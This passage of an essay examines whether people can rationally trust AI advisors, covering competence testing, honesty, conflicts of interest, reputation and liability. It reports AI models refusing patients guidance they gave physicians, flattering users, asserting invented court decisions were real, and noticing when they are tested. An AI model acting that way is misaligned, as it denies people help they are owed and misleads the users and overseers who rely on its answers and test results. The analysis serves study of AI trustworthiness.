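The saver may not care whether philosophers would call her attitude trust, as long as the advice is good. Simion and Kelp, whom Heersmink and colleagues quote, define trustworthy AI as "AI that meets the norms associated with its proper functioning". *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a system that reliably behaves honestly does the same job as an honest person, whatever its internal states. This standard concerns what the system does. High trust ratings are no evidence that a system meets it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues) treats the distinction between trust and trustworthiness as a basic principle.

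Motives still help predict behavior. If a friend cares about the saver, she will probably mention a hidden fee the saver never thought to ask about. Someone who knows only that an advisor has behaved well so far can't be as confident about what it will do when the incentives change. A defender of the functional view can answer that wider testing would solve this problem and that the advisor doesn't need an inner life. That seems right, but the tests must include cases in which the company would profit from bad advice.

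### Competence and the 3/n rule

An advisor can show competence by answering many questions of one kind correctly. Suppose the saver checks n answers, chosen at random from the kind she cares about, and finds no errors. If the advisor's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

She can treat an error rate as implausible if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. At an error rate of p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If she checks n answers and finds no errors, she can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 10% after 30 answers and 1% after 300. A single mistake among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

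The true error rate may be far lower than the limit, but showing that takes more checking. Someone who checks five answers a week needs more than a year to check the 300 required to show a rate below 1%. Even 1% may be too high for children's medicine, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 checked answers, which only a company or a testing organisation could manage.

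Short trials can miss serious problems. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses a test in which three AI tools for legal research hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Some answers cited invented sources, and others cited real sources that did not support the claim. A lawyer who asked ten questions of a tool with a 17% error rate would have about a 16% chance of seeing no mistakes.

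The rule also covers only questions like those the user checked. An assistant might make no errors on the 90% of questions that are easy to check but err on 30% of the rest. A user who checks 300 easy answers will find them all correct and may conclude that its error rate is below 1%, when it is 3% overall and 30% on the questions she cannot check. The saver can confirm an assistant's arithmetic within minutes but would have to wait decades to learn whether its advice on funds was good.

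An update can make an AI advisor's track record obsolete overnight, whereas friends usually change more gradually. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. If a developer changes a model every two months and a user checks 30 answers between changes, she can never establish that the current version's error rate is below 10%, unless she has reason to think the earlier results still apply.

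The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models often suspect they are being tested. Even a record from careful testing may therefore not predict how they ordinarily behave.

### Honesty

An honest advisor would tell the saver how sure it is, admit what it doesn't know, and continue to do both when she presses it. Karnatak and colleagues use the 2023 case of the lawyers who filed court decisions invented by ChatGPT to show why staying honest under questioning matters. Testing only ChatGPT's first answers would have caught the invented decisions but missed its later assurance that they were real.

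High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model recognises its limits. MetaMedQA, a benchmark, includes medical questions with no correct option, and models that did well on standard medical tests did not reliably identify them. Tests like this, and tests of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, are among the best evidence of honesty now available. A model's own account of its reasoning is weaker evidence. Users' experience doesn't help much either, because someone who finds a false answer usually can't tell an error from an attempt to mislead.

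An advisor that admits ignorance may look incompetent. AVA-AI, an assistant for people who work on development policy, at first had only about 50 reports to draw on and declined to answer 40–70% of questions, which its users took as a sign of weakness. After its library grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users began to treat a refusal as information about the evidence. Admitting ignorance therefore seems to earn trust mainly when the advisor is useful the rest of the time.

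### Loyalty and conflicts of interest

A competent advisor that is honest about its confidence could still serve someone else's interests. It could tell the saver only true things about the expensive fund and fail to mention the cheap one. Disclosing the conflict of interest would be a weak protection, since disclosure did not reduce a chatbot's influence in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues.

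Advertising creates the most obvious conflict of interest. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT and promised that the ads would not influence its answers. In Hawley's terms, this promise is a commitment, and outsiders can check whether the company keeps it. Even without advertisers, a company may earn more when people use its assistant for longer. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that this incentive could conflict with users' long-term interests.

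Developers also give their assistants standing instructions that users normally don't see, and businesses that build on a model can add their own. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, and then began publishing them. The published instructions are useful evidence, but training also shapes a model's answers, and users have no comparable text to read for that.

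An assistant that remembers its users can give more relevant advice, but the company that runs it also learns when they are short of money or lonely. Baier describes trust as letting someone look after a thing one values, with some freedom in how they do it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has betrayed that trust even if she meant well, because the parents had not asked her to redecorate. Someone who confides her troubles to a friend normally expects the friend to listen and keep them private. By the same reasoning, a user who describes her debts to get advice has not agreed to let the company use them to choose advertisements. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements in many countries. Users can read a privacy policy, but they can't easily see what effect a remembered fact has had.

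Developers may also make their models cautious to avoid blame, even when this leaves users without help. IatroBench, a 2026 benchmark by Karnatak and colleagues, presented 22 clinical cases to five models twice, once as a patient's question and once as a physician's. The medical facts were identical, but the models gave physicians more complete guidance. In one case, a psychiatrist was told in detail how to reduce a dose safely, while a patient with the same problem was told to see a professional. The cases involved people who had no access to the usual care or had already tried it without success. An automated judge found no harm from withheld help in 73% of the answers that a physician had rated harmful.

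The same method could test for commercial bias. A tester would ask for investment advice many times, changing only which fund pays the developer, and count how often the recommendation changes. If payment raised the share of answers that favour a fund from 50% to 55%, the tester would need about 1,600 answers with the payment and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A program could collect that many answers in a day, but a user could not detect the bias from the few questions she asks.

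### Whether the fear of losing users is enough

Self-interest can keep friends honest, and it might do the same for companies. Under the repeated-dealings condition, a lie is not worthwhile if the gain from it is smaller than the chance of losing the relationship multiplied by the relationship's future value.

In an invented example, a company earns £10 a month from each user of its AI advisor and values each month's income at 95% of the previous month's, so a user's future custom is worth 9.5 / 0.05 = £190. The company earns a £40 commission if the advisor steers her to an expensive fund. Honest advice is more profitable only if the chance of losing her over the steering is above 40/190, or about 21%. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is about 2 pence.

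Having many users makes no difference if each discovery stays private, because gains and losses grow together. But one user's discovery can become news. Suppose the company steers all of its 100,000 users, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding out and telling the press. Somebody almost certainly will. If a share s of all users then leaves, honesty pays only if

40 ≤ s × 190

At least 21% of users would have to leave to cancel out the company's £40 gain per user. If only 5% leave, the company loses £9.50 per user and keeps the £40. Users might well stay if rival assistants are no better or if their current one has stored years of useful information about them.

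If the company instead steers only 1,000 of the 100,000 users, it gains £40,000, and the chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 9.5%. A scandal that drove away 5% of all users, each worth £190, would cost £950,000, so the expected loss is about £90,000, more than the gain. Reputation therefore deters occasional dishonesty that would outrage everyone more effectively than it deters a bias that affects every user. This deterrent is weaker if the company is running out of money, because it then cares less about next year's subscriptions.

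### Accountability and duties of care

Where the fear of losing users is too weak to deter bad advice, legal liability can help. In the earlier example, the expensive fund cost a saver about £10,200 over 30 years. Even a 1% chance of having to repay that sum would cost the company £102 on average, more than the £40 commission. But a possible lawsuit three decades away is a weak threat, so it would help if regulators tested the advice while companies were still giving it.

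Lawyers and trustees generally have a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the client's interests before their own. It is much less clear whether a company has this duty when its general-purpose assistant answers a question about savings. Lawmakers have begun with narrower rules. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person. Operators must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and people harmed by a violation can sue. The law in effect creates a duty of care about particular dangers, but it would not stop a chatbot from recommending an expensive fund.

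At present, users often bear the consequences of an AI's mistakes. The lawyers fined over the invented court decisions had a professional duty to check them, but Karnatak and colleagues note that people differ in how much time, expertise and database access they have for checking. An accountable company would give users a way to report errors, and would correct them publicly and pay for some of the harm. A record of paid claims would be better evidence than a promise to take responsibility.

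One possible objection is that penalties produce only reliance, not trust, as with Pritchard's audited tax adviser. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker holds that a trustworthy person may be motivated by fear of penalties, as long as they act as they should. Whichever view is correct, a saver has good reason to prefer an advisor whose developer would have to compensate her.

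### Proposals for trustworthy advisors

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, want AI systems that gather and spread knowledge to have three properties. The first is demonstrable competence, with standards for each field agreed before wide release. Tests would cover whether a system keeps its knowledge current, such as whether learning of a new pope changes its answers about the Catholic Church's views. The second is falsifiability, meaning that a system can show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would change its conclusion. The third is "epistemically virtuous" behaviour, such as truthfulness, humility and readiness to revise a view.

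Under one set of proposals, AI agents would carry signed credentials that identify their developer and model version, and would log their exchanges with one another. When two agents disagreed, a third could examine the logs and decide between them. Developers would publish major updates and retract false outputs, while libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", collections of reference material checked by humans.

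Public update logs would directly help the saver, because she would know when her record of checked answers was out of date. The audit trail is more doubtful because, as Marchal and colleagues admit, a model's stated reasons may be rationalisations after the fact, and users often ignore long explanations. The third agent is a weak safeguard if it makes the same mistakes as the other two. Credentials, like signed photographs, can show where a claim came from but not that it is true, and the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out.

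They also suggest a market in which people choose between AI models with different approaches, supported by independent tests and clear labels. Some users would presumably choose a model that challenges them, but the research on sycophancy suggests that many would choose one that flatters them, and a label can't change that preference.

Karnatak and colleagues ask whether a particular person has adequate grounds to rely on a particular answer from an AI system, check it, challenge it or set it aside. Their framework, published in August 2026 and aimed at high-stakes professional work, sets three conditions. Epistemic humility requires the system to communicate its limits in a way the user can act on. Epistemic access requires that the user can trace claims to evidence, see why the system chose its sources, and contest the result. Resistance to epistemic injustice requires the system not to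 discount people's knowledge because of who they are. They illustrate the last condition with a 2024 audit in which models ranking résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of comparisons, although the qualifications were the same.

A system must meet all three conditions, and a high score on one can't make up for failure on another. This is a good reason to distrust overall "trustworthiness scores". A legal tool could indicate when its answers are uncertain and treat every user alike, yet give citations that take hours to check. An average score would hide that problem.

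But this requirement may be too strict. Suppose the father has checked 300 of a chatbot's dosage answers against the leaflets in medicine boxes and found them all correct, but the chatbot shows no sources and gives no way to contest an answer. The chatbot seems to fail the access condition, yet he has strong reason to believe its next answer about a similar medicine. Karnatak and colleagues could reply that his own checking gave him the access he needed, but then the condition would be more about the user's evidence than the system's design. They also acknowledge that their framework is not a measuring instrument, so evaluators must still decide how much humility or access is enough.

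They recommend "calibrated friction", which makes an answer harder to accept as the risk of relying on it rises. The saver might have to open the fee table before the assistant would help her transfer the money. Too much friction would be paternalistic, and friction can also draw attention to the wrong signal. If an assistant asks a careful user to look again at an inflated confidence figure, she may end up more convinced.

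Neither proposal deals fully with loyalty. A bank's chatbot could be accurate, admit uncertainty, show its sources and treat every customer equally, and still recommend the bank's expensive fund to all of them. Access to the evidence would help a customer who already suspected this and knew what to compare. Other customers would need someone to test the advice for bias, and a rule that makes the bank pay when the advice fails the test.
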